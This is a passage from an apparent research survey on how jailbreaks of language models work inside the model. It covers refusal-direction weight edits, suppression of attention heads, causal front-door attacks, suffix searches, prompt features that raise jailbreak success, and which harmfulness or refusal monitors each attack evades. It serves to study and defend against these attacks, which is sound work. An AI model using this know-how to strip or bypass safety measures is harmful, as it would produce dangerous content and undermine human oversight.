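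To test whether this component was reduced harmfulness, Ball and colleagues took the average difference between harmful questions and harmless rewrites of them, then measured how closely jailbroken requests aligned with it. In most models, jailbroken requests aligned with it much less than the plain harmful questions did, but the size of the drop did not predict success. Hiding the request among poetry tasks caused one of the largest drops on Vicuna 13B but succeeded on only 33% of requests, while an "evil confidant" role-play caused a smaller drop on Qwen1.5 14B and succeeded on 97%. The team calls this evidence correlational.

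Yin and colleagues examined individual attention heads. They started from the refusal direction $r$ in a middle layer and traced it backwards. If a component turns an input $x$ into $Wx$, its contribution along $r$ is

$$r \cdot (Wx) = (W^\top r) \cdot x,$$

so $W^\top r$ is the direction in the input that matters for refusal. Repeating the step for earlier layers gives a score for each head. They compared these scores on harmless requests, refused harmful requests, and the same harmful requests inside jailbreaks that worked.

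About 20 heads in each model, most of them in early layers, contributed less under attack. A similar number, mostly in middle layers, contributed more. Yin and colleagues then ran the models on plain harmful requests and pushed eight of the suppressed heads further against refusal. The attack success rate rose from about 0% to 95% in Llama 3 8B and 82% in Llama 2 7B. The same push on about 20 random heads raised it to only 4% and 10%. Suppressing a few heads is therefore enough to jailbreak these models, though the team does not claim that all real attacks work this way. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) reports a consistent result for Llama 2. The eight heads with the most influence on safety, selected separately for each prompt, have less combined influence on jailbreak prompts than on plain harmful ones.

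The table sets the measurements side by side.

| Study | Models | What was measured, and where | Result under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and colleagues | Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B, MPT 7B | Alignment with a harmfulness direction, after the request | Lower in most models, least so in MPT |
| Yin and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B | Each head's contribution to the refusal direction, after the request | Lower in some heads, higher in others |
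| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2 | Resemblance to harmful requests at the end of the request, and to refused ones at the end of the prompt | Refusal lower, harmfulness still high for some jailbreaks |

Ball and Yin appear to conflict mostly because they emphasize different things. Yin and colleagues report the average absolute activity of the heads in the middle layers. In Llama 2, it fell by 44% under attack, from 0.397 for plain harmful requests to 0.222. In Llama 3, it fell by 28%. The signal weakened but did not disappear, which is compatible with what Ball and colleagues saw in other models.

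Both studies also measured activations at token positions where, according to Zhao and colleagues, models represent refusal more than harm. Ball and colleagues knew of this problem and repeated their analysis with activations averaged over the whole request. The drop in what they call perceived harm was still there but smaller, except in MPT 7B. Part of the original drop may therefore reflect the decision to comply.

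Yin and colleagues found persistent activity, but the heads that became more active responded mainly to the tokens of the jailbreak, not to those of the harmful request. These heads may detect text that looks like an attack rather than harm itself. Running harmless requests inside the same jailbreak templates would help to show which they detect.

The effect on the model's internal harmfulness and refusal signals also depends on the type of jailbreak. *HARC* (2026) measures the two signals separately under three attacks. DAN, a role-play prompt, suppresses refusal but leaves harmfulness intact. PAIR, in which another model repeatedly rewrites the request, lowers harmfulness while refusal stays active. CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task, suppresses both. A study's average across attacks therefore depends on which attacks it includes. Under DAN and PAIR, both signals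 become strong again once the model is writing its answer, apparently too late to stop it.

If a jailbreak works because the model loses its internal signal that a request is harmful, restoring that signal should bring back refusal. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tests this on attacks that supply the opening words of the model's answer. Restoring the harm direction produced 17 to 34 percentage points more refusals than a random vector of equal size, but the random vector accounted for a third to a half of the total effect. Restoring the entire activation raised refusals to 100%, but so did inserting an activation from a harmless request, so the 100% rate reflects general disruption rather than recovered knowledge of harm.

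### Why particular jailbreaks work

Some studies examine how a single kind of jailbreak works inside the model. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) moved an agreeable opening from inside the user's message to just after it, where the model treats the words as the start of its own answer. They patched activations between the two versions, one attention head at a time, and found a few influential heads. The attack succeeded more often when they silenced some of these heads, which they called safety heads, and less often when they silenced others, which they called continuation heads.

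Multiplying the outputs of three safety heads by five lowered the attack's success rate against Llama 2 7B on AdvBench from 16.0% to 4.4%, while doing the same to three continuation heads raised it from 16.0% to 64.2%. These results link the idea of competing objectives, which Wei and colleagues had inferred from prompts alone, to specific heads inside a model.

Deng and colleagues also used Zhao and colleagues' test question, which asks the model whether a request is harmful. Silencing the safety heads in Llama 2 cut the share of harmful requests that the model identified as harmful from 89.0% to 51.5%. In Qwen2.5 7B, silencing the safety heads changed nothing, but multiplying their output by five reduced the share from 97.1% to 44.6%. The team concludes that these heads recognise harm in Llama 2 and carry out refusals in Qwen. If so, components that protect against the same attack can have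 different functions in different models. The evidence comes from two models and one type of jailbreak, and the answers were only 32 tokens long, too short to show whether the model went on to give useful help.

The format of a question can also prevent refusal, without any deliberate attack. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* tests Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on a public set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The models refused many of the questions when given no answer options, but almost none when asked to choose a letter. They answered the questions they would otherwise refuse about as accurately as the rest. A good score on such a test therefore shows what a model knows but is little evidence of whether it would refuse.

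The study converts the activations at each layer into a prediction of the next token. When questions included answer options, the probability of the correct letter in Llama jumped at layers 15 to 18. Without the options, the probability of a refusal rose gradually from about layer 11. At that layer, the activations for questions that Llama usually refused had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. The similarity was about 0.036 for the multiple-choice versions, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts.

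The proposed explanation is that choosing a letter competes with refusing. In Llama, silencing ten heads that promote the answer letters lowered the probability of the correct letter from 0.77 to about 0.65 and raised the probability of a refusal from under 0.01 to 0.05. Silencing random heads had little effect, so some competition seems real, but it was small, and weaker still in Qwen. The refusal signal was also already low at layer 11, so the later jump at layers 15 to 18 could not have caused this. The instruction to answer with a letter may weaken refusal directly.

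An attribution graph is a map of which internal features influence which others on a given prompt. Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, built such graphs for 30 pairs of prompts in Llama 2 7B. For the strongest paths in the harmless prompt's graph, they measured how much the influence along each path changed in the attack's graph:

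$$R(p) = \frac{|A(p;\tilde x) - A(p;x)|}{A(p;x) + \epsilon},$$

where $A(p;x)$ multiplies the influences along path $p$ for the harmless prompt $x$, $\tilde x$ is the attack, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

This measure of rerouting correlated with attack success at 0.46. Three other measures, including a count of suppressed features, had no significant relationship with success. But only four of the 30 attacks succeeded, so a single different outcome could change the correlation considerably. The pairs also matched harmless questions about subjects such as cooking with attempts to obtain dangerous information, so the changed paths may reflect the change of topic as much as the jailbreak. When Wagle and colleagues removed the three most important features from each of the four successful attacks, all four still worked. They think this suggests that the cause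 is spread over many features, but they may equally have removed the wrong ones.

### What an attacker and a defender should expect

If several mechanisms could each trigger refusal alone, removing one direction would have little effect, because the others would still trigger it. The 2024 results are evidence against this for openly harmful requests. If several signals instead add up to one decision, an attacker only needs to remove a large enough part of the total, and the best target is whatever the signals share. An attacker who computes a direction from one narrow kind of request should then expect the model to keep refusing other kinds.

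If harm and refusal have separate signals, an attacker who removes only the refusal signal should get a model that complies while still representing the request as harmful. Similarly, when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, the harmfulness signal changed little. And if refusal competes with continuation, an attacker can strengthen the continuation mechanism without changing the refusal mechanism.

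Monitoring only the refusal direction is risky for a defender, because many successful attacks suppress it. The harmfulness signal persists under some of those attacks, and later monitors use it. But the three attacks in *HARC* show that either signal can fail. While the model reads the prompt, a harmfulness monitor would catch DAN but miss PAIR, a refusal monitor would catch PAIR but miss DAN, and both would miss CodeAttack.

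## 2026: attacks derived from explicit causal models

Most of the attacks described so far came from experiments, such as removing a direction or patching an attention head. Three papers from 2026 claim a larger role for causal analysis. One derives an attack from a theorem about hidden common causes, another picks its targets by scoring attention heads for causal importance, and the third learns a causal graph from tens of thousands of jailbreak attempts. All three report that their methods work, but an attack can succeed even if the theory behind it is poor. Showing that the causal analysis helped requires comparing each attack with a version that lacks its causal part.

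### Confounders, mediators and the front-door formula

A confounder is a variable that influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect. *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) uses the example of smoking and lung cancer. If an unknown gene made people more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer, smokers would have higher cancer rates even if smoking were harmless. Researchers who could measure the gene would compare smokers and non-smokers with the same version of it. If they couldn't measure it, the obvious alternative would be to force people to smoke in an experiment, which researchers can't do.

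Front-door adjustment, which Pearl published in 1995, sometimes gives the answer anyway. It relies on a mediator, a variable through which the cause acts, such as tar in the lungs. As *Addressing an extreme positivity violation to distinguish the causal effects of surgery* (2025) puts the conditions, the mediator must carry the whole effect, and no unmeasured factor may confound the link from cause to mediator or the link from mediator to outcome. With $A$ for the cause, $S$ for the mediator and $Y$ for the outcome, the formula is

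$$P(y \mid do(a)) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid a) \sum_{a'} P(y \mid a', s)\,P(a').$$

The outer sum weights each value of the mediator by how often the cause produces it. The inner sum gives the outcome for each value, averaged over smokers and non-smokers in their normal proportions.

Suppose that half of all people smoke, and that 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have tar in their lungs. Among non-smokers, the cancer risk is 10% without tar and 20% with it. Among smokers, it is 30% without tar and 40% with it. Overall, smokers have a 39% risk and non-smokers 11%, a gap of 28 points. Averaged over both groups, the risk is 30% with tar and 20% without. Making everyone smoke would therefore give a risk of $0.9 \times 30 + 0.1 \times 20 = 29\%$, and making nobody smoke would give 21%. Smoking causes 8 points of the gap, and the gene accounts for the other 20.

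This calculation needs the risk for smokers without tar and for non-smokers with it. If every smoker had tar and no non-smoker did, neither group would exist and the formula could not be calculated. *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* lists as a separate requirement that every value of the mediator must occur both with and without the cause. It adds that researchers have rarely used the front-door method, perhaps because its conditions are hard to meet.

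### Whether refusal fits the front-door model

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), who are not the team behind *Don't Say No*, apply this scheme to jailbreaks in *Causal Front-Door Adjustment for Robust Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs*. In their causal model, $A$ is the language model's internal representation of a request, $Y$ is its response, and the mediator $S$ is the task the request describes. They treat the safety mechanism as the confounder, an unobserved influence on both $A$ and $Y$. The attacker wants to know how the language model would respond to the task without that influence.

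The safety mechanism is a strange confounder, though. Unlike a gene, which exists before a person smokes and isn't changed by smoking, a refusal signal appears because the model has read a harmful request. The 2025 work on separate signals for harm and refusal suggests an order, with harmfulness represented at the end of the request and refusal a few tokens later. If the request produces the representation, which produces the safety signal, which produces the refusal, then the safety signal is a mediator. The safety training stored in the weights does exist before the request, but it can't be the confounder either, because the weights are the same for every request to a given model, and something that never varies can't create a correlation across requests.

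If the safety signal is a mediator, part of the representation's effect reaches the response without passing through the task $S$, which violates the formula's condition that $S$ carry the whole effect. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) proves that this is the only one of Pearl's conditions that is strictly necessary. Whenever some path from cause to outcome avoids the mediator, the formula gives a wrong answer for some probabilities consistent with the causal graph. The other conditions can fail in some graphs without making the formula wrong.

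An attacker also probably doesn't want the quantity on the left of the formula. Let $A$ be the whole residual stream at some layer while the model reads a harmful request. Forcing $A$ to take the value it already has changes nothing, so the model refuses as before. Front-door adjustment was invented for cases where the experiment is impossible, but anyone with white-box access can easily do this experiment by running the model.

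A further problem arises when Zhou and colleagues put the formula to use. They approximate the task as a fixed function of the activations, $S \approx f(A)$, which turns the formula into

$$P(y \mid do(a)) \approx \sum_{a'} P(y \mid a', S = f(a))\,P(a').$$

The sum now pairs the activations $a'$ from one request with the task $f(a)$ from another. For example, one term includes the probability of a response when the activations are those for a cake recipe but the task is writing malware. Since the activations determine the task, this combination never occurs, like the smoker without tar, and the probability is undefined. One could restrict the sum to activations that share the same task, but the result would no longer be the front-door formula.

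### The weight edit and its ablation

Zhou and colleagues describe the fixed function as a conceptual approximation, and they never compute the sum. They find a direction $d$ of length 1 that they associate with the model's defences, and edit a weight matrix:

$$W' = W - W d d^\top.$$

Since $W'd = Wd - Wd = 0$, the part of the input along $d$ no longer affects the matrix's output. As the formula is written, the edit stops a matrix from reading a direction. Arditi and colleagues used a closely related edit that stops components from writing along one.

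They argue that the edit stands in for the inner sum, because both make the output insensitive to the safety signal. But an output that doesn't vary with the signal need not equal the average output over the signal's values. Suppose a model refuses a task exactly when its safety signal is on, which is in half of all cases. Averaging over the cases gives a refusal rate of 50%, while deleting the signal gives 0%, so only the deletion is a jailbreak.

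Their method for finding $d$ is new. Arditi and colleagues compared harmful requests with harmless ones, which differ in topic as well as in harm. Zhou and colleagues took 100 harmful requests that the model refused and paired each with jailbroken versions that it answered, so the topic stays the same while the model's behaviour changes. They then decomposed the activations at the last token into features with a sparse autoencoder, looked for the features that changed most within the pairs, and tried to filter out those that reflected only the jailbreak's wording. Finally, they checked that removing the chosen direction turned refusals into answers. Because that check intervenes on an internal part of the model, the method is a causal attack whether or not one accepts the theory.

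The theory includes a proof that a sparse autoencoder recovers the true factors behind the data, up to their order and scale. The proof assumes a smooth one-to-one mapping between factors and data, which is possible only if there are as many factors as dimensions. The dictionary used for Llama 2 7B has about 32,000 features for activations with 4,096 dimensions, so the proof doesn't cover it.

The ablation is more informative because it keeps the edit fixed and varies only how the direction is found. The success rates are averages over Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on HarmBench.

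| Prompts compared | Activations used | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless requests | Ordinary | 38.17% |
| Same request, refused and answered | Ordinary | 48.50% |
| Harmful and harmless requests | Sparse autoencoder features | 60.50% |
| Same request, refused and answered | Sparse autoencoder features | 99.45% |

Matched pairs alone add about 10 points and the autoencoder alone adds about 22. Together they exceed the 71% expected if the gains were additive, so each seems to make the other more useful. A plausible reason is that matched pairs remove differences in topic but introduce differences in wording, which the autoencoder can then separate from the refusal signal. In another test, intervening on random features gave a success rate of only 5.20%, so the choice of features matters.

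These results are good evidence that this is a better way to find a direction, but they don't support the front-door model, because no row in the table uses its formula or depends on safety being a confounder. Comparing cases that differ as little as possible is ordinary experimental practice and would be just as sensible if safety were a mediator. Zhou and colleagues nonetheless take their results as support for treating a jailbreak as the removal of confounding.

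The 99.45% success rate includes the 100 requests they used to find the direction, but even if every failure fell among the remaining requests, the rate on those would still be about 99%. The answers also stayed fluent, though this doesn't show that they were correct or useful. Their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, was 9.35, compared with 8.55 after the random intervention and 652 when the same procedure was applied to raw neurons.

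### Ranking attention heads by silencing them

Head-Masked Nullspace Steering, the attack that Pramanik, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking the Matrix*, propose, needs no causal graph. It silences one attention head at a time and measures how much the model's prediction of the next token changes:

$$\Delta_{\ell,h} = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{\tilde P_i^{(\ell,h)}}.$$

Here $P_i$ is the normal probability of token $i$, and $\tilde P_i^{(\ell,h)}$ is its probability with head $h$ in layer $\ell$ silenced. The sum is the KL divergence between the two predictions. The attack silences the highest-scoring heads together, adds a small random vector to the residual stream at the last token, and lets the model answer. If a judge doesn't rate the answer a success, the attack ranks the heads again, draws a new vector and retries, up to ten times.

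The score measures a head's influence on the next token, which isn't quite the same as its influence on refusal, though the two overlap when the model is about to refuse. If the first token of a refusal has a probability of 99%, a head whose silencing cuts this to 50% scores about 0.64 (treating all other tokens as one), while a head whose silencing raises it to 99.9% scores about 0.01. But a head also scores highly if silencing it scrambles the model's language, because that too makes the refusal less likely. CASPER's layer scores had the same weakness in 2023.

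As a control, Pramanik and colleagues silenced random heads instead. They did this on Phi-3 Medium, a model with 14 billion parameters, using prompts from AdvBench, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Version of the attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 96.8% |
| Random vector, no heads silenced | 89.5% |
| Chosen heads silenced, no vector | 87.9% |
| Random heads silenced, with vector | 81.4% |

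Choosing the heads by their scores raises the attack's success rate by 15.4 percentage points. If the unmodified model would never have answered, localisation explains about 16% of the attack's success, and disturbing arbitrary heads achieves the rest. The effect looks larger as a drop in the failure rate, from 18.6% to 3.2%, which suggests that choosing the heads matters for the most resistant requests. Three other randomised controls, such as shuffling the identities of the heads, had success rates of 82.7% to 84.3%.

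A success rate of 81.4% is remarkable for a random intervention. Pushing random heads had far less effect in Yin and colleagues' tests on two Llama models. Phi-3 may simply be easier to disturb. But the attack also gets up to ten attempts, samples its answers at random, and counts as successful if any attempt works. A model that answered a harmful request 15% of the time would do so at least once in ten independent attempts with probability

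$$1 - 0.85^{10} \approx 0.80,$$

without any intervention at all.

Ruling this out would require sampling the unmodified model equally often and applying the same judge, a test Pramanik and colleagues do not report. They gave competing prompt attacks extra attempts to match the computation their own attack used, but did not do the same for the plain requests. The closest figure comes from a separate set of multi-turn conversations, where Phi-3 gave harmful answers in 4.8% of cases without any of the tested attacks. If every request had that chance on each attempt, ten attempts would succeed 39% of the time, and choosing the heads would explain about a quarter of the attack's remaining gain. In practice some requests are much harder than others, so repetition would probably help less. The missing test matters most for their largest target, Llama 3.1 70B, because the version they link to is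 Meta's base model, released without safety training.

The small size of the random vector is another reason to suspect repetition. Its size is a fraction $\alpha$ of the activation's root mean square, which equals the activation's length divided by the square root of its number of dimensions. With the values of $\alpha$ they used and several thousand dimensions, the vector is less than 1% of the activation's length, whereas Zhao and colleagues pushed by half the length. Such a small nudge in a random direction seems unlikely to overturn refusals on its own, yet the version with no silenced heads succeeded on 89.5% of requests.

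The full method still reached 93.8% when allowed only one attempt, which counts against this explanation. But the same row lists an average of 2.4 queries per success, which is impossible with one attempt, so the row must contain an error. Other figures also conflict, such as the success rate against Phi-3 under a defence called SmoothLLM, which is 41.0% in one table and 95.6% in another.

The "nullspace" in the method's name refers to making the vector perpendicular to everything the silenced heads could write, so that those heads can't cancel it. This guarantee is correct but redundant, because silenced heads write nothing and so can't cancel any vector. Making a random vector perpendicular also changes it only slightly, because in thousands of dimensions it is already mostly perpendicular to what a few heads can write. Yet skipping this step lowered success to 82.7%, below the rate with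 no vector at all, a drop that the mathematics gives no reason to expect.

Pramanik and colleagues' random controls don't support their conclusion that safety training concentrates refusal in a small, locatable set of attention heads. They themselves attribute about 55% of the attack's remaining failures to "distributed safety". The judges also saw only the model's answer, not the attacker's request, so they could not check whether the answer addressed it.

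### Learning causes from 35,000 attempts

In *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) look for the causes of jailbreaks in the wording of prompts. They combined 100 jailbreak templates with 50 harmful queries and sent all 5,000 prompts to seven models, for 35,000 attempts. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and include GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and three sizes of Qwen. The team described each prompt by 37 readable features, such as its length, its number of task steps, whether its tone is commanding, and whether it gives the model an admirable character to play. They used simple rules for some of the labels and GPT-4o for the rest. They also sorted the responses into five types, which can overlap: harmful content, warnings, refusals, positive guidance and neutral answers.

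Their system, Causal Analyst, performs causal discovery, which means inferring a graph of causes and effects from data. It searches for a matrix $A$ of link strengths between variables that reproduces the data well, on the condition that the links never form a loop:

$$\mathrm{tr}\big[(I + \alpha\,(A \odot A))^m\big] - m = 0.$$

Here $m$ is the number of variables, $\alpha$ is a positive constant, and $A \odot A$ squares each entry of $A$. For two variables linked with strength $p$ in one direction and $q$ in the other, the left side equals $2\alpha^2 p^2 q^2$, which is zero only if at least one of the links is missing. Because the condition is smooth, the system can search by gradient descent instead of trying one graph after another.

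A loop-free graph can fit the data without being causal. If two features tend to occur together, either may cause the other, or something else may cause both. Methods of this kind choose between these possibilities by making assumptions, usually that the data include every important common cause, that the relationships have a form the method can represent, and that no two effects happen to cancel out. Pan and colleagues also decided in advance to allow only 628 of the 1,764 possible links between their 42 variables, so their own judgement shaped part of the graph.

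The assumption about common causes is particularly doubtful here, because people write templates in genres. Someone who writes a role-play is likely to include an admirable character, a background story and several steps. These features then occur together because of the genre, and the data contain few examples of one without the others. The size of the dataset doesn't solve this, because many of the features describe the template and not the query. Comparisons between those features rest on about 100 templates, however many answers each one has produced.

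The learned graph has 213 links. The table of leading direct causes of harmful answers lists encryption, a positive character, a background task, the number of task steps and the amount of background information. The same five lead the list for warnings, and four are on the list for refusals. These factors may well affect how models respond, but the harmful-answer list doesn't single out what makes an answer harmful.

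To check the graph, the team shuffled the data so that features no longer matched responses, and trained the system again. It still found 78 links. The original graph had 213 links and the two graphs differ by 135, which implies that all 78 also appear in the original. Many of them are probably links between features, which the shuffling was not meant to disturb. The test shows that the other 135 links depend on real associations in the data, but not that those associations are causal. Shuffling destroys both correlation and causation, so a method that found only correlations would also pass.

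Better evidence comes from changing the prompts. Pan and colleagues trained a model to rewrite failed prompts by strengthening the features that the graph marks as direct causes. On their own data, this raised the attack success rate by 0.7 points for Llama 3 and by 4.4 for Qwen, the largest gain among the four models they tested. Padding the prompts to a similar length had little effect on Qwen and slightly lowered success on Llama 3, so length doesn't explain the gains. But they didn't test whether strengthening features that merely correlate with success works as well, which would show whether the causal graph helps. They also trained the rewriting model on pairs of weakened and original jailbreak templates, so it may simply have learned to write better jailbreaks.

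They did compare a system with and without the graph on a defensive task, recovering the real request from a disguised prompt. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average word overlap with a reference answer was 21.67 with the graph and 16.23 without it. That is some evidence that the graph contains useful information, but showing that its causal structure helps would require a test with a scrambled graph.

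Experimenters can find causes in prompts more simply by writing the prompts themselves and changing one feature at a time, or assigning features at random, instead of inferring causes from templates that other people wrote. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt did this on a small scale in 2023, when they replaced an agreeable opening with a neutral greeting.

### Causes in the prompt and causes in the model

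Causal Analyst is not a causal attack in the sense used here, because it doesn't target an internal part of the model. A feature of a prompt can cause jailbreaks even when the mechanism is unknown. For example, adding task steps might draw the model's attention away from the harmful words, weaken its representation of harm, or strengthen its tendency to continue the text. The mechanism might also differ between models.

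Knowing an internal cause doesn't reveal which words will trigger it either, so Winninger and colleagues had to search for suffixes after finding their target. Anyone who can send text to a model can use a finding about prompt features. A company can screen for those features, but an attacker can then avoid them. An internal cause is harder to avoid, provided that every successful attack has to act through it. Front-door adjustment requires the same of its mediator, and *HARC* suggests that neither the harm signal nor the refusal signal meets this requirement alone.

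To connect the two levels, researchers could change a single feature of a prompt, find the internal signal that changes with it, and then restore that signal while keeping the changed prompt. If the model refuses again, the feature probably affected refusal through that signal. *Seeing No Evil* reports a similar experiment, which restored the model's attention to its safety instructions without repairing the altered image.

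## How cheap and how successful the attacks are

A jailbreak takes compute time both to prepare and to run on each request. For a weight edit, most of that time goes into preparation, because the edited model then answers at its normal speed. A suffix search needs less preparation but can take minutes or hours for a single request. Published comparisons often report only the smaller of the two times.

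The table lists the claims for five attacks, with "B" for billions of parameters. All the models date from 2023 or 2024.

| Attack | White-box access | One-off preparation | Cost per request | Models | Judge | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 weight edit (Arditi and colleagues) | Once, to edit the weights | Under $5 of computing for a 70B model | Only the answer itself | Llama 2 and Qwen, 7B to 72B | HarmBench classifier | 4.4–84.3% with system prompt, 61.0–79.9% without |
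| Subspace Rerouting with probes (Winninger and colleagues) | During the search | Training probes on paired requests | Seconds to minutes of search | Four models, 1B to 3B | Word filter, language model, some manual checks | 80–91% |
| Hijacking-enhanced GCG (Ben-Tov and colleagues) | During the search | One GCG run per suffix | Only the answer itself | Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 1.5B, Llama 3.1 8B | StrongREJECT classifier | 9.5–38.6% of new requests per suffix |
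| Nullspace Steering (Pramanik and colleagues) | During every answer | Tuning on 579 requests | About two answers and 32 internal passes | Llama 2 7B, Phi-3 14B, Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o and, separately, GPT-5 | 86–99% (GPT-4o), 80–96% (GPT-5) |
| Front-Door attack (Zhou and colleagues) | Once, to edit the weights | Finding a direction from 100 requests with working jailbreaks | 2.4 seconds | Four models, 7B to 9B | HarmBench classifier | 99.1–99.7% |

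The figures in the last column can't be used to rank the attacks, because the teams attacked different models, chose different requests and judged the answers differently. Unlike the other figures, the one for hijacking-enhanced GCG measures how many new requests an average suffix works on.

### The weight edit and the system prompt

The success of the 2024 edit depends heavily on whether the model receives its default system prompt. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reports the success rates on 159 HarmBench requests. Its rates for plain requests and for GCG were measured with the system prompt.

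| Model | Plain request | GCG | Edit, with system prompt | Edit, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 34.5% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 28.0% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 36.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.5% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 83.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | – | 78.0% | 79.2% |

HarmBench's rules call for the default system prompt. That makes sense for a hosted model, whose users can't remove the prompt, but anyone able to edit the weights can also leave it out. Without the prompt, the edit works on 79.9% of requests to Llama 2 7B and on most requests to each of the six models. With the prompt, GCG did better than the edit on every Llama 2 model, though it has to run a new search for each request.

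Llama 2's system prompt contains explicit safety rules, while Qwen's is minimal, which may partly explain the models' different results. Further tests by Arditi and colleagues suggest that the two model families may also respond differently to system prompts in general.

Zhou and colleagues tested their Front-Door attack with default system prompts. On Llama 2 7B, they report a success rate of 99.1% for their attack and 22.6% for the 2024 edit. An attacker who deletes the system prompt would get about 80% from the 2024 edit, so the practical gain is closer to 20 points than 77. That is still a large improvement, assuming the two sets of HarmBench requests are about equally hard.

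### What the 2.4 seconds leave out

Zhou and colleagues report 2.4 seconds per request for their attack, compared with about 45 seconds for PAIR, 340 for GCG and 425 for AutoDAN. They acknowledge that the timings come from different hardware and exclude the work of finding the direction and editing the weights, so the 2.4 seconds covers only the time the edited model takes to write an answer. The 2024 edit, which the comparison omits, would be just as fast. Since weight edits in general share this speed, the Front-Door attack's own contribution is its higher success rate.

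It is also harder to prepare, because each of its 100 calibration requests must come with a jailbreak that already works on the model. Zhou and colleagues obtained these jailbreaks with older attacks such as GCG, PAIR and TAP, which is similar to PAIR.

Their own figures allow a rough estimate of what this costs. GCG succeeded on 32.5% of requests to Llama 2 7B, so collecting 100 successes would take about 308 attempts. At 340 seconds each, that comes to

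$$308 \times 340 \text{ s} \approx 105{,}000 \text{ s} \approx 29 \text{ hours}.$$

The preparation adds about 205 seconds per request when spread over HarmBench's 510 behaviours, which removes most of the advantage over GCG. It adds only about 10 seconds per request over 10,000 requests, so it matters little to someone who uses the edited model heavily or shares it with others.

On Llama 3.1 8B, GCG succeeded on 15.7% of requests. One attempt at each of the 510 behaviours would produce about 80 working jailbreaks, fewer than the attack requires, so an attacker would have to add other methods or try again. The attack also requires a sparse autoencoder for the target model. Zhou and colleagues used autoencoders that others had trained and published, but an attacker targeting a model without one would have to train it.

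The reported success rate includes the 100 calibration requests, though as calculated earlier, this can't explain the result. It is less clear how well a direction found on one set of requests works on another. For AdvBench, the team calibrated again on 100 of its 520 requests and reached success rates of 98.5% on Llama 2 7B and 99.2% on Mistral 7B. Applying the HarmBench direction to AdvBench unchanged would have been a stronger test, because it would show whether an attacker has to prepare only once.

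The Mistral result is also weak evidence of how well the method works, because other attacks succeed almost every time on a Mistral 7B model. In figures that Zhou and colleagues take from another paper, AutoDAN reached 99.5% and GCG 96.9%. Results on Llama 2 7B are more informative because the same attacks succeeded less often on that model, with GCG reaching 47.8% and AutoDAN 13.0%.

### Prompt searches: seconds or hours

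Winninger and colleagues make the strongest speed claim for a prompt search. They report that their method, Subspace Rerouting, jailbroke Llama 3.2 1B in as little as 14 seconds. Their GCG baseline took 94 minutes per attempt on the same model and succeeded in 13 of 245 attempts, or about 30 hours per success. On Llama 3.2 3B, all 24 GCG attempts failed after 117 minutes each, while Subspace Rerouting with probes succeeded on 80% of requests.

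The comparison depends heavily on how the baseline was run. GCG took Winninger and colleagues 35 to 117 minutes, but Zhou and colleagues report 340 seconds per attempt on models several times larger. Differences in hardware and search length could explain the gap. Subspace Rerouting is probably still faster than GCG, because it can stop each trial run partway through the model, but a speed-up of several hundred times applies only to Winninger and colleagues' baseline.

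The baseline's success rates also need care. On Gemma 2 2B, GCG succeeded in 20% of single attempts and on 53% of requests within ten attempts. The main comparison uses the 53%, which is generous to GCG. The same figures show how little repetition can add. If every attempt had an independent 20% chance, ten attempts would succeed with probability

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89.$$

The measured rate is much lower, so some requests must be far harder than others. Repeated attempts probably also help Nullspace Steering less than the earlier calculations imply, since those assumed independent attempts.

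Subspace Rerouting takes effort beyond its running time. Winninger and colleagues describe the attack as hard to perform because it has so many settings, including the choice of layers, and they could not test the combinations systematically. Its suffixes hardly transfer, so an attacker also has to repeat the search for each new target.

When a suffix works on many requests, the compute used to find it is spread over all of them, as with a weight edit. Ben-Tov and colleagues changed GCG's objective to also reward hijacking attention, then measured the share of new harmful requests on which each suffix worked. They ran the whole experiment three times, and each figure is an average over suffixes made for ten different requests.

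| Model | Plain GCG | With hijacking reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.10% | 9.45% | 4.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.18% | 20.88% | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35.08% | 38.60% | 1.1 |

The gain of "up to ×5" is a 4.5-fold gain on Llama, rounded up, and it starts from a very low success rate. Even the improved suffixes fail on nine out of ten new requests to that model. On Qwen the gain is 3.5 percentage points, but it may be noise because each success rate has a stated uncertainty of about 3 points. Gemma has the largest gain in percentage points.

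The usual way to make a universal suffix is to optimise it on several requests at once, which takes about as much compute as a separate search for each. With the compute for ten searches, an attacker can therefore produce either one jointly optimised suffix or ten individual ones. With the hijacking reward, 63% of the individual suffixes for Llama beat the joint one, compared with 37.5% for plain GCG. On Gemma only 6% did, and in one of the three repetitions none did. To benefit, the attacker also has to test the ten suffixes to find the best, which the compute budget does not include.

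### Queries and operations

Pramanik and colleagues report that Nullspace Steering needs about two queries per success, compared with seven to nine for ArrAttack, the strongest other attack they tested, and 12 to 14 for AutoDAN. Each query is one finished answer. Between answers, Nullspace Steering also runs the model internally to rank the attention heads, an average of 32 times per success.

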